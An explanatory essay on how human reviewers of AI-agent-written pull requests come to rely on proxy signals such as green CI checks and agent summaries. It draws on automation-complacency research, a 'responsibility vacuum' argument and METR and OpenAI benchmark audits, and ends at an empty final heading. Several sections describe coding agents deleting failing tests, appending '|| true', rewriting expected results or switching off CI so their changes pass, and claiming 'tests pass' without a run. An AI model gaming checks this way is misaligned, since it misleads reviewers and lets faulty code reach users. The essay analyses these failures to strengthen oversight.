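# Automation complacency and proxy signals in human code review

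## What a reviewer sees and what an approval records

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author examine a change to a program before it takes effect. On many software projects, the author submits the proposed change as a pull request, which a reviewer checks and approves before anyone merges it into the project. Automated tests run on each proposal and report pass or fail, and AI systems now often write a summary or first review of the change. These indicators take seconds to read, while the code can take an hour, and a reviewer can approve the change based on the indicators alone. Researchers who study pilots, air-traffic controllers and clinicians use the terms automation complacency and automation bias for the wider habit of relying too heavily on automation.

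The habit matters more now that much code comes from AI agents, programs that write, run and revise code with little human help. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in its stock-market prospectus that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn. Both figures are self-reported. The prospectus does not define "contribution" and, for several of its metrics, does not claim outside verification.

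Engineers can produce more code with coding agents, but they read no faster than before. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human code review "has become a new bottleneck". Anthropic cautions that line counts overstate productivity. They are less misleading as a measure of reviewers' workload, since somebody has to read the lines. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that Pichai cited a 30% rise in code submissions in the four weeks after Google launched its Argon system, along with a fall of about a third in reversed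 changes. Chen and Stratton (2026) provide better evidence, from outside the AI labs, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They used work records from 718 firms and found that after firms adopted coding agents, review times rose, more changes needed revision and reviews carried more comments.

### One pull request, from submission to merge

In an invented example, a web shop wants its support staff to refund customers up to €100 and leave larger refunds to a manager. Someone writes this up as an issue, a request in the project's task list, and a developer gives the issue to a coding agent. The agent edits four files, runs some tests and opens a pull request on GitHub, a site that hosts code for many software projects. GitHub bars authors from approving their own pull requests. It also bars a developer who gave a task to Copilot, GitHub's own agent, from approving the result, according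 to GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request*. The shop follows the same rule for its agent, so a colleague reviews the pull request.

A reviewer can look at the change itself or at indicators that stand in for it. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), a conceptual paper on the approval of agent-written code, builds its argument on this distinction. A primary artifact is the thing under review, meaning the code, the record of what the agent did, or the running behaviour of the program. A proxy signal is an easily checked substitute for the primary artifact, such as a green check, a coverage figure (the share of the code that the tests execute) or an agent's summary.

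In the description at the top of the page, the agent wrote that the change adds a €100 refund limit for support staff and that all tests pass. Both statements are proxy signals. The claim about the tests would read the same whether it was an accurate account of a test run or a bare assertion. Romanchuk and Bondar illustrate the problem with code that accepts an agent's work if its output contains the phrase "tests: pass", even if no test ever ran. The linked issue, one click away in the sidebar, is the standard for judging the change and the only place where a person wrote down what the shop wanted.

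The reviewer next sees the diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes. The diff is a primary artifact and is slow to read. GitHub recommends reviewing it one file at a time, and the reviewer can mark each finished file as "Viewed", which collapses the file and advances a progress bar. The mark is optional, and she can set it without reading the file. The lines that determine whether a change is correct may also be in files that the change didn't touch. To find out how the refund code behaves, she may have to open those files or run the program, which GitHub lets her do in an online workspace. She can also ask Copilot to summarise the goals of the pull request. GitHub offers this summary as preparation for line-by-line review, but nothing in the workflow stops her from using it as a substitute.

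The execution trace is the step-by-step record of what a program or agent did, including the commands it ran and their results. The diff cannot replace it, because the diff only compares the finished code with the old code. Suppose the agent wrote a test for partial refunds, ran it, got a failure and deleted the test before submitting. The test would not appear in the diff, and only the trace would show the failure. GitHub's instructions take the reviewer through the issue, the files, the comments and the verdict, but include no step for reading a trace.

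Meanwhile, continuous integration (CI) has automatically built and tested the proposed change, and the reviewer sees the result as pass or fail. A typical run builds the program to check that the parts fit together. It also runs the project's existing tests, small programs that feed set inputs to the code and compare the results with expected ones, and applies style rules, which programmers call linting. Romanchuk and Bondar point out that code can build despite an unsound design, pass its tests when there are too few of them, and satisfy every style rule while doing something nobody asked for.

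Let *f(x)* be what the changed program does with input *x*, *w(x)* what the team wants it to do, and *e(x)* the result that the test's author recorded as correct. Passing tests establish that *f(x) = e(x)* for the inputs in the test suite. An approval ought to mean that *f(x) = w(x)* for every input that matters. The tests can pass while the program is wrong on one of those inputs, either because the suite omits it or because *e(x)* differs from *w(x)*. The second case is a real possibility when one agent has written both the code and its tests from the same misreading of the issue.

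In the refund case, the agent added the limit only to the code for full refunds. Partial refunds run through a second branch, which has no limit and which no test covers, so a support worker can now refund all but one cent of a €5,000 order. The build, tests and style checks all pass, and the reviewer sees a green check. A fault like this, which passes every automated check shown to the reviewer, is a silent defect. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* lists a missing permission check on an untested branch among the typical faults of agent-written code, along with off-by-one errors when results span several pages and faults that appear only under heavy traffic.

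A green check does not even guarantee that the job ran. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports "Success" and does not block a merge, even if the project requires the check, and anyone with write permission can set the state of any status check by hand. An agent whose change fails CI can also edit the CI instead of fixing the change. GitHub warns reviewers about agents that remove tests, skip the linting step or append *|| true* to a test command, which makes the command report success even if the tests fail. The reviewer can find most of this out. The "Checks" tab can hold build logs and test results, which amount to an execution trace of the CI run, and from them she could learn which tests ran and that none concerned partial refunds. However, the green check appears on the main page, while she has to open the tab to see the logs.

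A reviewer also sees comments from people and software. GitHub reports that more than one in five code reviews on its site now involve an agent. A comment on a particular line directs the reviewer to a primary artifact. The absence of comments and a colleague's earlier approval are both proxy signals. Copilot's approvals do not count towards a merge, but they appear in the same part of the sidebar as the human approvals that do.

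The reviewer then gives her verdict. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three options: "Comment", "Approve" and "Request changes". By choosing "Approve", she signals that the changes are ready to merge. If the project's rules require an approval and passing checks, the pull request now has both. Someone merges it, and the refund code goes live. Owners and administrators can merge without any approval.

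### The approval record

A GitHub approval does not record how carefully the reviewer checked the code. According to *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, GitHub's reference for programs that read or write reviews, the record the site returns contains, apart from links and identifiers, the reviewer's account and relation to the project, any review text, the verdict, the time of submission and the version of the code to which the verdict applies. It has no field for when the reviewer started, which files she opened or marked as viewed, or whether she looked at a log. If one reviewer spends an hour reading the diff and neighbouring files, running the program and trying to break it, and another only glances at a green check, their approvals of two equally sound pull requests can look the same apart from name and time.

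The text field could help distinguish careful approvals from careless ones, but GitHub requires text only with "Comment" and "Request changes". A careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may well leave the field empty, and a careless one can type "LGTM" ("looks good to me") in a second. GitHub recommends a ten-minute routine for reviewing an agent's pull request, including three minutes for tracing the most important path through the code. If the reviewer finds no problems, the approval doesn't record whether they followed that routine.

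Romanchuk and Bondar claim that, in general, audit records look the same whether an approval rests on inspection or on proxy signals. They offer no data, so their paper cannot show how common the second kind of approval is, but the list of fields is enough to support their claim, at least for GitHub. Researchers who want to measure how often people approve code without reading it therefore have to start from a record that doesn't show whether the reviewer read it.

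Timestamps can rule out a full reading after the pull request opened, but they cannot confirm one. If a reviewer approves two thousand changed lines forty seconds after the pull request opens, she did not read them in that time, though she may have seen the code earlier, at a colleague's desk or in a draft. A gap of two days shows very little, since the pull request may have waited in a queue for all but a minute of it. GitHub also archives the data from checks after 400 days and deletes it ten days later, whereas nobody can delete a submitted review. An investigator who looks into the refund fault two years later may therefore find the approval but no details of the CI run that prompted it.

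The figures on AI-written code have the same ambiguity. Pichai describes Google's 75% as code that is AI-generated "and approved by engineers". This figure counts approvals but doesn't measure how many of the engineers read the code, or how closely.

### Complacency, bias and two kinds of error

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Observers usually detect it only when the person misses a failure. Automation bias means relying on an automated cue instead of looking for information oneself, and therefore repeating the cue's errors. A complacent reviewer stops examining what a green check mark is based on, while a biased reviewer accepts an automated verdict on a question she could have answered by looking. In practice the two overlap, and some researchers have proposed treating them as a single phenomenon.

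The first definition depends heavily on the word "warrants". It is sensible to approve a spelling correction in a help page after a glance at the green check. The same glance is too little for the refund change, because CI detects broken builds very well but detects missing permission rules only where somebody thought to write a test for them. Judging whether a reviewer was complacent therefore requires some idea of how reliable the signal is for that kind of fault. A missed fault doesn't prove complacency, since people who read every line also miss faults.

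Relying on automation produces errors of omission and errors of commission. In an omission error, the person misses a problem that the automation also missed. For example, CI raised no alarm about the partial-refund branch, so the reviewer assumed it had no fault and approved.

In a commission error, the person follows the automation when it is wrong. In another version of the story, the agent did limit partial refunds, but an automated reviewer comments that the limit is redundant because the calling function already applies it, and suggests deleting the line. The calling function applies no such limit, and the human reviewer could confirm this by opening one more file. She endorses the suggestion without checking, and the agent deletes a working safeguard on her instruction.

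After the commission error, an investigator can read the bad advice and the reviewer's agreement to it in the comment thread. The omission error leaves an approval, probably with no text, that looks like one given after a sound review.

Neither error alone is enough to identify its cause. The reviewer who let the partial refunds through may have had time to look further but relied on the green check more than its accuracy warranted, which is over-trust. Or she may have had no time to open the file because eleven more pull requests were waiting, which is displacement of engagement, regardless of what she thought of the check.

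## Two explanations: too much trust or too little capacity

Over-trust implies that the reviewer could have inspected the change more closely, while displacement of engagement implies that she lacked the capacity to, so the two need different remedies. A team can show an over-trusting reviewer which faults its tests don't cover, and she can then open the files she used to skip. That may not help an overloaded reviewer, who may already know about the gaps but have no time to open the files.

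Psychologists began studying why people miss automation failures decades before coding agents existed. Their explanations mostly start from the person watching the automation, whereas Romanchuk and Bondar start from the number of changes that arrive for review.

### Misuse and the allocation of attention

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), divided how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is choosing to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to miss its failures or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it. Abuse happens when designers automate a function, and managers introduce the result, without due regard for how it affects human performance.

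A reviewer with a free hour who approves the refund change after a glance at the green check is misusing CI. Disuse often begins with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who ignore how rare the fault is. If 20 of every 1,000 changes contain a security fault, and a scanner flags 90% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones, it will flag 18 faulty changes and 98 sound ones. More than four in five of its alarms are then false, and a reviewer who has followed up a dozen alarms may stop checking them. The reviewer has much better reason to rely on the scanner when it raises no alarm, since only 2 of the 884 changes it passes contain a fault of the kind it looks for.

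Parasuraman and Riley list workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable its state indicators are among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation. All of them matter in code review. CI may be right about dozens of changes in a row, and GitHub reports "Success" for a job that never ran, so reviewers rarely see a reason to doubt the result.

They partly blame the employer for what they call abuse. When managers automate without thinking about the people who remain, the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation, which promotes misuse. Bainbridge (1983) had made a similar point about industrial operators. She wrote that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the tasks that the designer cannot think how to automate, and may give little thought to supporting the person who does them. Reviewing agent-written code can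 be one of these leftover tasks, because the agent writes the code but the project's rules still require the developer to approve it.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the empirical studies of complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately, and explained both through attention. They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. In their model, the outcome depends on the person, the situation and the automation together, so a complacent disposition is not enough to explain a missed failure.

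For a reviewer, the competing tasks might be her own code, a colleague's question and a fault in the live shop. Nobody else will deal with those, whereas CI has already processed the pull request. She may turn to the other work without believing that CI is good at finding missing permission rules. Attention can explain commission errors too. A reviewer who accepts an automated comment that the refund limit is redundant has not paid attention to the calling function, where she would have seen that the comment was wrong.

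Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), still separate automation bias, which incorrect advice triggers, from complacency, which missing advice exposes. A reviewer can be prone to one and not the other. For example, she may distrust every comment an AI reviewer makes but take the absence of comments as a sign that the code is sound.

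Competition for attention is compatible with both over-trust and displacement. The reviewer could have inspected the change more closely if her other work could have waited until the next day, but she may not have had that choice if her manager wanted all of it finished by evening.

### When it is right not to check

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to the label of complacency, arguing that using it means blaming the operator for behaviour that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). Part of their objection is mathematical. The best way to monitor a very reliable source is to look at it rarely, and anyone who looks rarely will miss some of its few failures. A missed failure alone therefore does not prove complacency. According to SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, some critics demand evidence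 that the observer looked less often than was optimal in the circumstances, but the optimum is very hard to define rigorously.

A rough version for code review is easy to write down. Let *p* be the probability that a change contains a serious fault although every signal is good, *d* the probability that a full reading would find the fault, *L* the cost of the fault in minutes of work, and *r* the length of the reading in minutes. Reading the change is worthwhile if

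*p × d × L > r*

In a hypothetical case, a fault takes 40 hours to repair, and reading a change takes 20 minutes and finds half of all faults. Reading saves time overall only if more than one change in sixty is faulty. If the true rate is one in a hundred, reading a hundred changes takes 2,000 minutes and saves an average of 1,200 minutes of repair. Approving all hundred based on their signals is then the better choice, even though it lets through about one fault.

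The calculation justifies skipping fewer readings than it seems to, because *p* is an average. If one change in ten touches permissions, one in ten of those is faulty, and all other changes are sound, the overall rate is still one in a hundred. But a 20-minute reading of a permission change saves 120 minutes on average, so the reviewer should read every one of them. She also needs some way of knowing *p*. If she never reads changes, she can't tell whether that policy is justified unless somebody else reads a share of them or traces faults back after release. The loss from a fault may also fall on other people. If the shop loses money on a bad refund and the reviewer loses time by reading, it suits her to read less than would suit the shop.

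*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where people handled several tasks and a machine handled one. The model assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This counts against the idea that reliability justifies rarer checks, but the result applies only to that simulation and its cost function. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation had higher monitoring costs under the model, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse.

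Investigators often use the label without any such calculation. Aerossurance reports that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found "complacency and over familiarity" to be the most common factor in incidents involving track workers since 2005, occurring in 75% of them, and raises the possibility that it was a convenient label. Innes-Jones (2012), whose proposal Aerossurance discusses, would ask instead whether the person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. The same question is useful in code review. One reviewer might approve a change because he believes that the tests cover partial refunds, while another suspects that they don't but approves it anyway because nothing has gone wrong so far. A list of untested branches would correct the first reviewer's mistaken belief, but the second would learn little from it that she didn't already suspect.

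### Authority without capacity

Kitchen Soap (2013), a blog on software operations, observed that people working only with other people can go at their own rate, but when people work with computers, the automated part sets the pace. Romanchuk and Bondar build their explanation on this mismatch. They define generation throughput (*G*) as the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, and verification capacity (*H*) as the number that a person can meaningfully verify in that time. A team can raise *G* almost without limit by running more agents in parallel and splitting work into more tasks, but *H* grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers.

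To verify a change meaningfully, a reviewer must understand the change, its implications and its risks. Seeing that CI is green doesn't count as verification. The capacity to verify depends on time, attention, working memory, and access to the code, the execution trace and knowledge of the business. An expert with no time and an unhurried reviewer without access to the trace both lack capacity for the decision.

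Authority is the formal right to make the decision take effect, whether or not the person understands it. Romanchuk and Bondar speak of a responsibility vacuum if a decision *D* has taken effect and no entity *E*, human or otherwise, had both authority and capacity:

*Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))*

In the refund case the reviewer had authority, but if eleven other pull requests left her no time to read this one, she lacked capacity. A support manager who tried a partial refund might have noticed the missing limit within a minute, but the manager had no part in the approval. An investigator who later looks for someone who understood the decision will find nobody by following the trail from the reviewer to the passing CI checks to the agent's own report that it had finished.

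Romanchuk and Bondar call this kind of approval "ritual review". The reviewer still signs, but her signature no longer depends on whether she understands the change. This can happen even when nobody is dishonest or careless, the reviewer follows the procedure, and the tests work as intended.

While *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer can understand each change and answer for it. Once *G* exceeds *τH*, she has less time per decision than she needs to understand the change. The threshold *τ* depends on the difficulty of the decisions and the reviewer's expertise and tools. Romanchuk and Bondar describe the crossing as a "phase transition", in which verification stops working as a basis for decisions rather than gradually getting worse. When *G* is far above *H*, ritual review dominates. Better tools or training can raise the threshold, but a high enough arrival rate will always exceed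 it.

Romanchuk and Bondar list several conditions for this conclusion. *G* must be able to exceed any fixed *H*. Each change must need its own human sign-off, and responsibility must attach to single decisions, with nobody responsible for the results of a whole batch. The organisation must also favour speed over depth. They restrict the argument to decisions that are irreversible or costly to get wrong, and they count merges among these. A team can usually reverse a merge, but reversing the refund change would not recover money the shop had already paid out.

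They conclude that under overload, reliance on proxy signals is "not a cognitive bias but a structural necessity". An overloaded reviewer would approve a change based on the green check even if she knew exactly how little the green check proves. They contrast this with automation complacency, which they describe as a tendency to over-trust, citing Parasuraman and Riley. The contrast is too sharp, since Parasuraman and Riley count workload among the factors that affect monitoring and say that bad decisions by designers and managers promote misuse.

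Romanchuk and Bondar offer an argument without measurements. They deliberately don't define *H* in a way that a researcher could apply in practice, and say their claim requires only that *τ* exist, whatever its value. Even if the argument is sound, it may not help a team with twelve changes a day determine whether it has passed the threshold.

Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that when a team adds another automated CI check after a failure, as teams commonly do, it draws a reviewer at the limit of her capacity further away from diffs and traces. She has more signals to read in the same amount of time, and because signals take less effort to read than code, she shifts her effort towards them. Over time, the team's habits adapt to the signals, and people stop routinely using the code and traces, although everyone can still open them. *H* then falls even if the team keeps the same staff and hours.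 Romanchuk and Bondar do not dispute that each check works correctly.

### A two-hour example

An invented example shows how over-trust and displacement can be told apart. A reviewer has 120 minutes a day for reviews. She has to look at the signals on every change, which takes 2 minutes each, and a full reading takes 20 minutes more. If *G* changes arrive, the signals take *s* minutes per change and a full reading takes *r* minutes, the number of changes she can read is

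*n = (120 − s × G) / r*

rounded down, and never more than *G*.

| Changes (*G*) | Signals, minutes per change (*s*) | Full reading, minutes per change (*r*) | Minutes left for reading | Changes she can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 110 | 5 |
| 30 | 2 | 20 | 60 | 3 |
| 30 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 | 20 | 30 | 1 |
| 30 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 3 |

With five changes, she can read everything and finish ten minutes early. Suppose she reads one and approves the other four based on their signals. She has used 30 minutes and has 90 left, so displacement cannot explain the four unread changes. Approving them unread is over-trust if they resemble the refund change, but a sensible use of her time if they are spelling corrections.

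With thirty changes, checking the signals takes one of her two hours, and she can read three changes in the other. She has no time to read the remaining 27, however sceptical she is about CI. If she reads none of the thirty and leaves the second hour unused, both explanations apply, because she lacked the time to read 27 changes and trusted the signals too much to read the other three. If checking the signals takes 4 minutes per change, it uses all 120 minutes and she can't read any.

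Time is only a rough measure of capacity. A reviewer with 90 free minutes at the end of a hard day may not have 90 minutes of concentration left. Somebody also chose to give her 120 minutes rather than 300. If Wilmers and colleagues' estimate is right, Anthropic's non-technical staff are in a similar position. They could read everything their agents produce, but it would take half their working week.

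### Weak points in the structural argument

The claim about CI depends on how added checks affect reading time. Suppose that new checks raise the time a reviewer spends on signals from 2 minutes per change to 3. If reading a change still takes 20 minutes, she can read one of the thirty changes instead of three, as Romanchuk and Bondar would predict. But if the checks also halve the reading time, for instance because she no longer has to work out by hand whether an old feature still behaves as before, she can still read three. In general, added checks let her read more changes if they shorten each reading by a larger proportion than they shorten the total time left for reading. Romanchuk and Bondar do not measure either reduction.

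Extra checks may also take the reviewer no more time. Twelve passing checks can appear as one green mark, which she can read as quickly as if it stood for ten. Added checks could then lead her to read less only by making her feel safer, which would be over-trust. Romanchuk and Bondar cite Parasuraman and Riley at this point on people's tendency to rely on automated cues. Their claim about CI therefore draws on the psychological explanation that they set aside when they call reliance a necessity.

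Checks can also reduce the number of changes that reach her. If they send ten of the thirty back to the agent first, she spends an hour looking at signals for the other twenty, at 3 minutes each, and has time to read three of them. Some of this reduction is temporary, since the agent will probably resubmit the ten.

Romanchuk and Bondar assert the sudden threshold but do not derive it. If checking the signals takes 2 minutes per change and reading takes 20, the reviewer can read all of five changes, five of ten, four of twenty and three of thirty. The share she reads falls steadily, with no point at which the nature of the review changes. A sudden collapse would follow if she divided her time equally among the changes. With six changes, she would have 20 minutes for each, leaving 18 for reading after she checked the signals. Adding the sixth change would therefore mean that she no longer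 read any of them fully, although an 18-minute reading would surely still find some faults. Romanchuk and Bondar's reasoning about the time per decision fits a reviewer who works like this. A reviewer who instead reads the three riskiest changes fully can continue to verify code far beyond the supposed threshold, provided that she can tell which changes are risky.

"Necessity" is also too strong a word, because she can let the queue grow. If she fully examines five changes a day and leaves another 25 waiting each day, the backlog will reach 250 after ten working days, and others will have to notice it. She can also refuse to approve a change that is too large to understand. Chen and Stratton found longer reviews, which suggests that some reviewers slow the work down when volume rises, although part of the added time may be waiting.

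Romanchuk and Bondar assume that the organisation favours speed over depth, which makes these responses unlikely. The assumption may be accurate in a company that penalises reviewers for delay. The necessity then comes from the company's policy as well as the arithmetic, and the company could change it by running fewer agents.

### How each cause can produce the other

Overload can lead a reviewer to trust proxy signals too much. Suppose she starts out sceptical of them but approves 27 changes a day unread because she has no time to read them. Most cause no trouble. A fault like the one in partial refunds may not surface for months, and she may never hear about it. Her experience will look like evidence that the signals are good enough, and when the load drops back to five changes a day, she may still read only one.

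Aerossurance describes a similar inference by track workers near Doncaster, England, in 2015. They had walked back from their work site without incident while trains were running, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. This time they had a near miss. The whole team later agreed that complacency was a factor.

Lack of practice may also slow the reviewer's reading. If she becomes less familiar with the code and a full reading takes her 30 minutes instead of 20, she can read only three of five changes in her two hours. Displacement then affects her even on a quiet day. This is one way *H* could fall with no change in staff or hours, as Romanchuk and Bondar expect.

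Overload also raises the standard that the signals have to meet. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper, compares a patch that a developer reads before accepting it with an identical patch that an agent commits without review. It argues that the severity of a possible failure matters more without review, because nobody will notice a subtle fault until the program fails in use. An overloaded team can move from the first situation to the second without changing any rule. It may have written its tests to help a person who reads the code, and once that person stops reading, the tests are the only safeguard. Reliance on the tests that was reasonable while someone also read the diff can then be excessive, even though the tests are as accurate as before.

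Over-trust can create overload. A reviewer who approves thirty changes in an hour because she thinks the green check is enough still records thirty valid approvals. Her manager may conclude that she can review thirty changes a day and plan for forty. At forty, checking the signals takes 80 of her 120 minutes, so she could read only two changes even if she wanted to read more. Like the reviewer, the manager has relied on a proxy signal, treating her approvals as proof of inspection. Parasuraman and Riley's category of abuse covers this kind of planning, in which managers expand automation without regard for its effect on the people who supervise it.

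After a few months, the reviewer may lack the time to read the code and also believe she does not need to. Her approvals will not show which came first. To find out which one keeps her from reading now, someone would have to give her more time, or better information about what the signals miss, and see whether she reads more.

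## How much a passing check or an agent's summary tells

Whether a reviewer relies too much on a green check depends on how many of the changes that pass are faulty. Suppose, in an invented example, that agents submit 100 changes, of which 20 are faulty. Half of the faulty changes pass the tests, as do 95% of the sound ones. The reviewer then sees 86 green checks, 76 on sound changes and 10 on faulty ones, so 11.6% of the passing changes are faulty. In general, if *q* is the share of all changes that are faulty, *a* the share of faulty changes that pass and *b* the share of sound changes that pass, then

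*faulty share of passing changes = q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × b)*

The tests in this example cut the fault rate from 20% to 11.6%, but that doesn't justify approving changes unread. If a fault takes 40 hours to repair and a 20-minute reading finds half of all faults, as in the earlier calculation, reading a passing change saves about 140 minutes of repair on average.

The table shows what happens to the same 100 changes under different tests.

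| Tests | Faulty changes that pass (of 20) | Sound changes that pass (of 80) | Faulty share of passes | Faulty share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 76 | 11.6% | 71.4% |
| Weak: 90% of faulty changes pass | 18 | 76 | 19.1% | 33.3% |
| Too strict: half of the original passes now fail | 5 | 38 | 11.6% | 26.3% |
| Switched off: everything passes | 20 | 80 | 20.0% | no failures |

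With weak tests, 18 of 94 passing changes are faulty, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from a green check. Tests that are too strict mainly make a failure less informative. In the table, they reject the same proportion of sound and faulty changes, which leaves a pass exactly as informative as before. If they rejected only sound changes, the faulty share of passes would rise somewhat, because fewer sound changes would pass alongside the same ten faulty ones.

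### Passing tests and mergeable code

Nobody has measured *a* for ordinary projects, but METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human judgement of the same code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. 38% of the agent's attempts passed tests that those developers had written and the agent never saw. METR's staff then examined 15 of the resulting pull requests by hand and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

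Only four of those 15 pull requests had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one did not complete the task correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing pull request up to standard. Four pull requests are too few to estimate how often passing ones have these problems, and the people judging them did not maintain the projects.

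The follow-up by METR (2026) was larger and used real maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from issues in open-source Python projects. A program grades each solution by running tests hidden from the model. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, without being told whether a person or a model wrote them. For each one, they said whether they would merge it and, if not, whether the main problem was code quality, damage to other code or a failure to fix the issue.

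Maintainers can disagree about sound code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as the ceiling and divided the models' merge rates by it, so a model with a raw merge rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate on average, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a sound patch from a model as one from a person.

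The formula shouldn't use "half" as the faulty share of passing changes. Some of the rejected code worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and the checks were never meant to test style. The maintainers could also have missed silent defects in the code they accepted. The rejections for broken or missing functionality are closer to the refund fault, and METR found these among passing pull requests too.

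The study's conditions also differed from ordinary review. METR could not run CI on old versions of the projects, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. That statement is a proxy signal, and if it made them more lenient, the true gap is wider. But the maintainers were paid by the hour, with a bonus for reviews their peers rated highly, so they had more reason to read closely than a reviewer with a backlog of pull requests. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR says that later models might do better.

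### Which way a bad test errs

The hidden tests in SWE-bench come from pull requests that real projects merged, so some of their flaws are those of ordinary project tests. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description.

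Most of these flaws cause tests to reject correct code. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. One test file imported a function called *get_annotation*, so any solution that used another name failed, even if it worked. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. In one case, the description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three faults.

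These results give a reviewer reason to question a failing check but not a passing one. They also overstate how common bad tests are, because OpenAI examined problems that models repeatedly failed, and tests that reject correct code cause such failures. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests and found wrongly rejected code in only one of 27 issues, but the sample was small and not random.

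OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, so a manager who uses the score to predict its work on new code will expect too much. Memorisation does not make a particular passing patch faulty, since the memorised patch may be the one the maintainers accepted.

Tests that check too little are the greater danger to someone who approves code because its tests pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates how common such tests are in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Among these, investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a review by five engineers per task found 249. The agents' review put low-coverage tests,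 which an incomplete solution can pass, at 4.1% of the benchmark. The engineers named them as the most common issue in 9.4%.

Even the higher figure may be too low. The filter drew partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that checks too little leaves no failure to investigate. The figure is also a share of tasks, whereas *a* is a share of faulty changes. One weak test can let through every faulty change to the code it covers, or none if the agents make only mistakes that it catches.

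### When an agent edits the tests that judge it

In both benchmarks and in METR's first study, people wrote the tests, and the agent could neither see nor change them. An agent working on a real pull request can usually do both. A pass is evidence because a faulty change would have been more likely to fail, which depends on the agent having no control over what counts as failing. If the agent edits the tests or CI configuration used to check its own change, the check becomes circular.

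Suppose a developer at the web shop had written a test requiring the program to refuse a partial refund of €300 to a support worker. The agent's code allows the refund, so the test fails. The agent could add the missing limit, or it could change the expected result from "refused" to "allowed". In the earlier notation, the second option changes *e(x)* to match *f(x)*, and the resulting pass would not show whether *f(x)* matched *w(x)*, what the shop wanted. If the agent instead made CI ignore failing tests, every change would pass, as in the last row of the table, and 20% of the passing changes would be faulty, the same share as before any testing.

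The agent may treat the old test as out of date without intending to cheat, and sometimes it will be right, because changing what the program should do often requires changing the tests. New tests based on the agent's misreading of the issue are a milder form of the same problem, since they can still catch mistakes in how it carries out its plan.

Edits to test files are a poor sign of tampering. In the experiments of *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which is expected when the task asks for new tests. A search for tampering found no added markers to skip tests, and no case in which the agent's version of the tests passed while the project's original tests failed.

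Running the original tests against the new code, as that search did, makes the check more independent of the agent, because the agent cannot have adapted those tests to its change. This works for behaviour that was supposed to stay the same. The old tests may not cover new behaviour, such as the refund limit, so somebody other than the agent has to supply the expected results or read the ones the agent wrote.

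In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) call uninspected changes of this kind "circular verification failure". Of the merged agent-written pull requests they studied from June and July 2025, about 4.5% changed application code together with deployment files, a category that includes CI configuration. Many of these were merged without human review. The 4.5% is only loosely related to the number of circular checks, because it includes changes to files that don't affect the tests, such as server settings, and leaves out pull requests in which the agent rewrote a test but didn't change the deployment files. Counting edited files also doesn't show whether a check was weakened or strengthened.

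### What agents leave out of their reports

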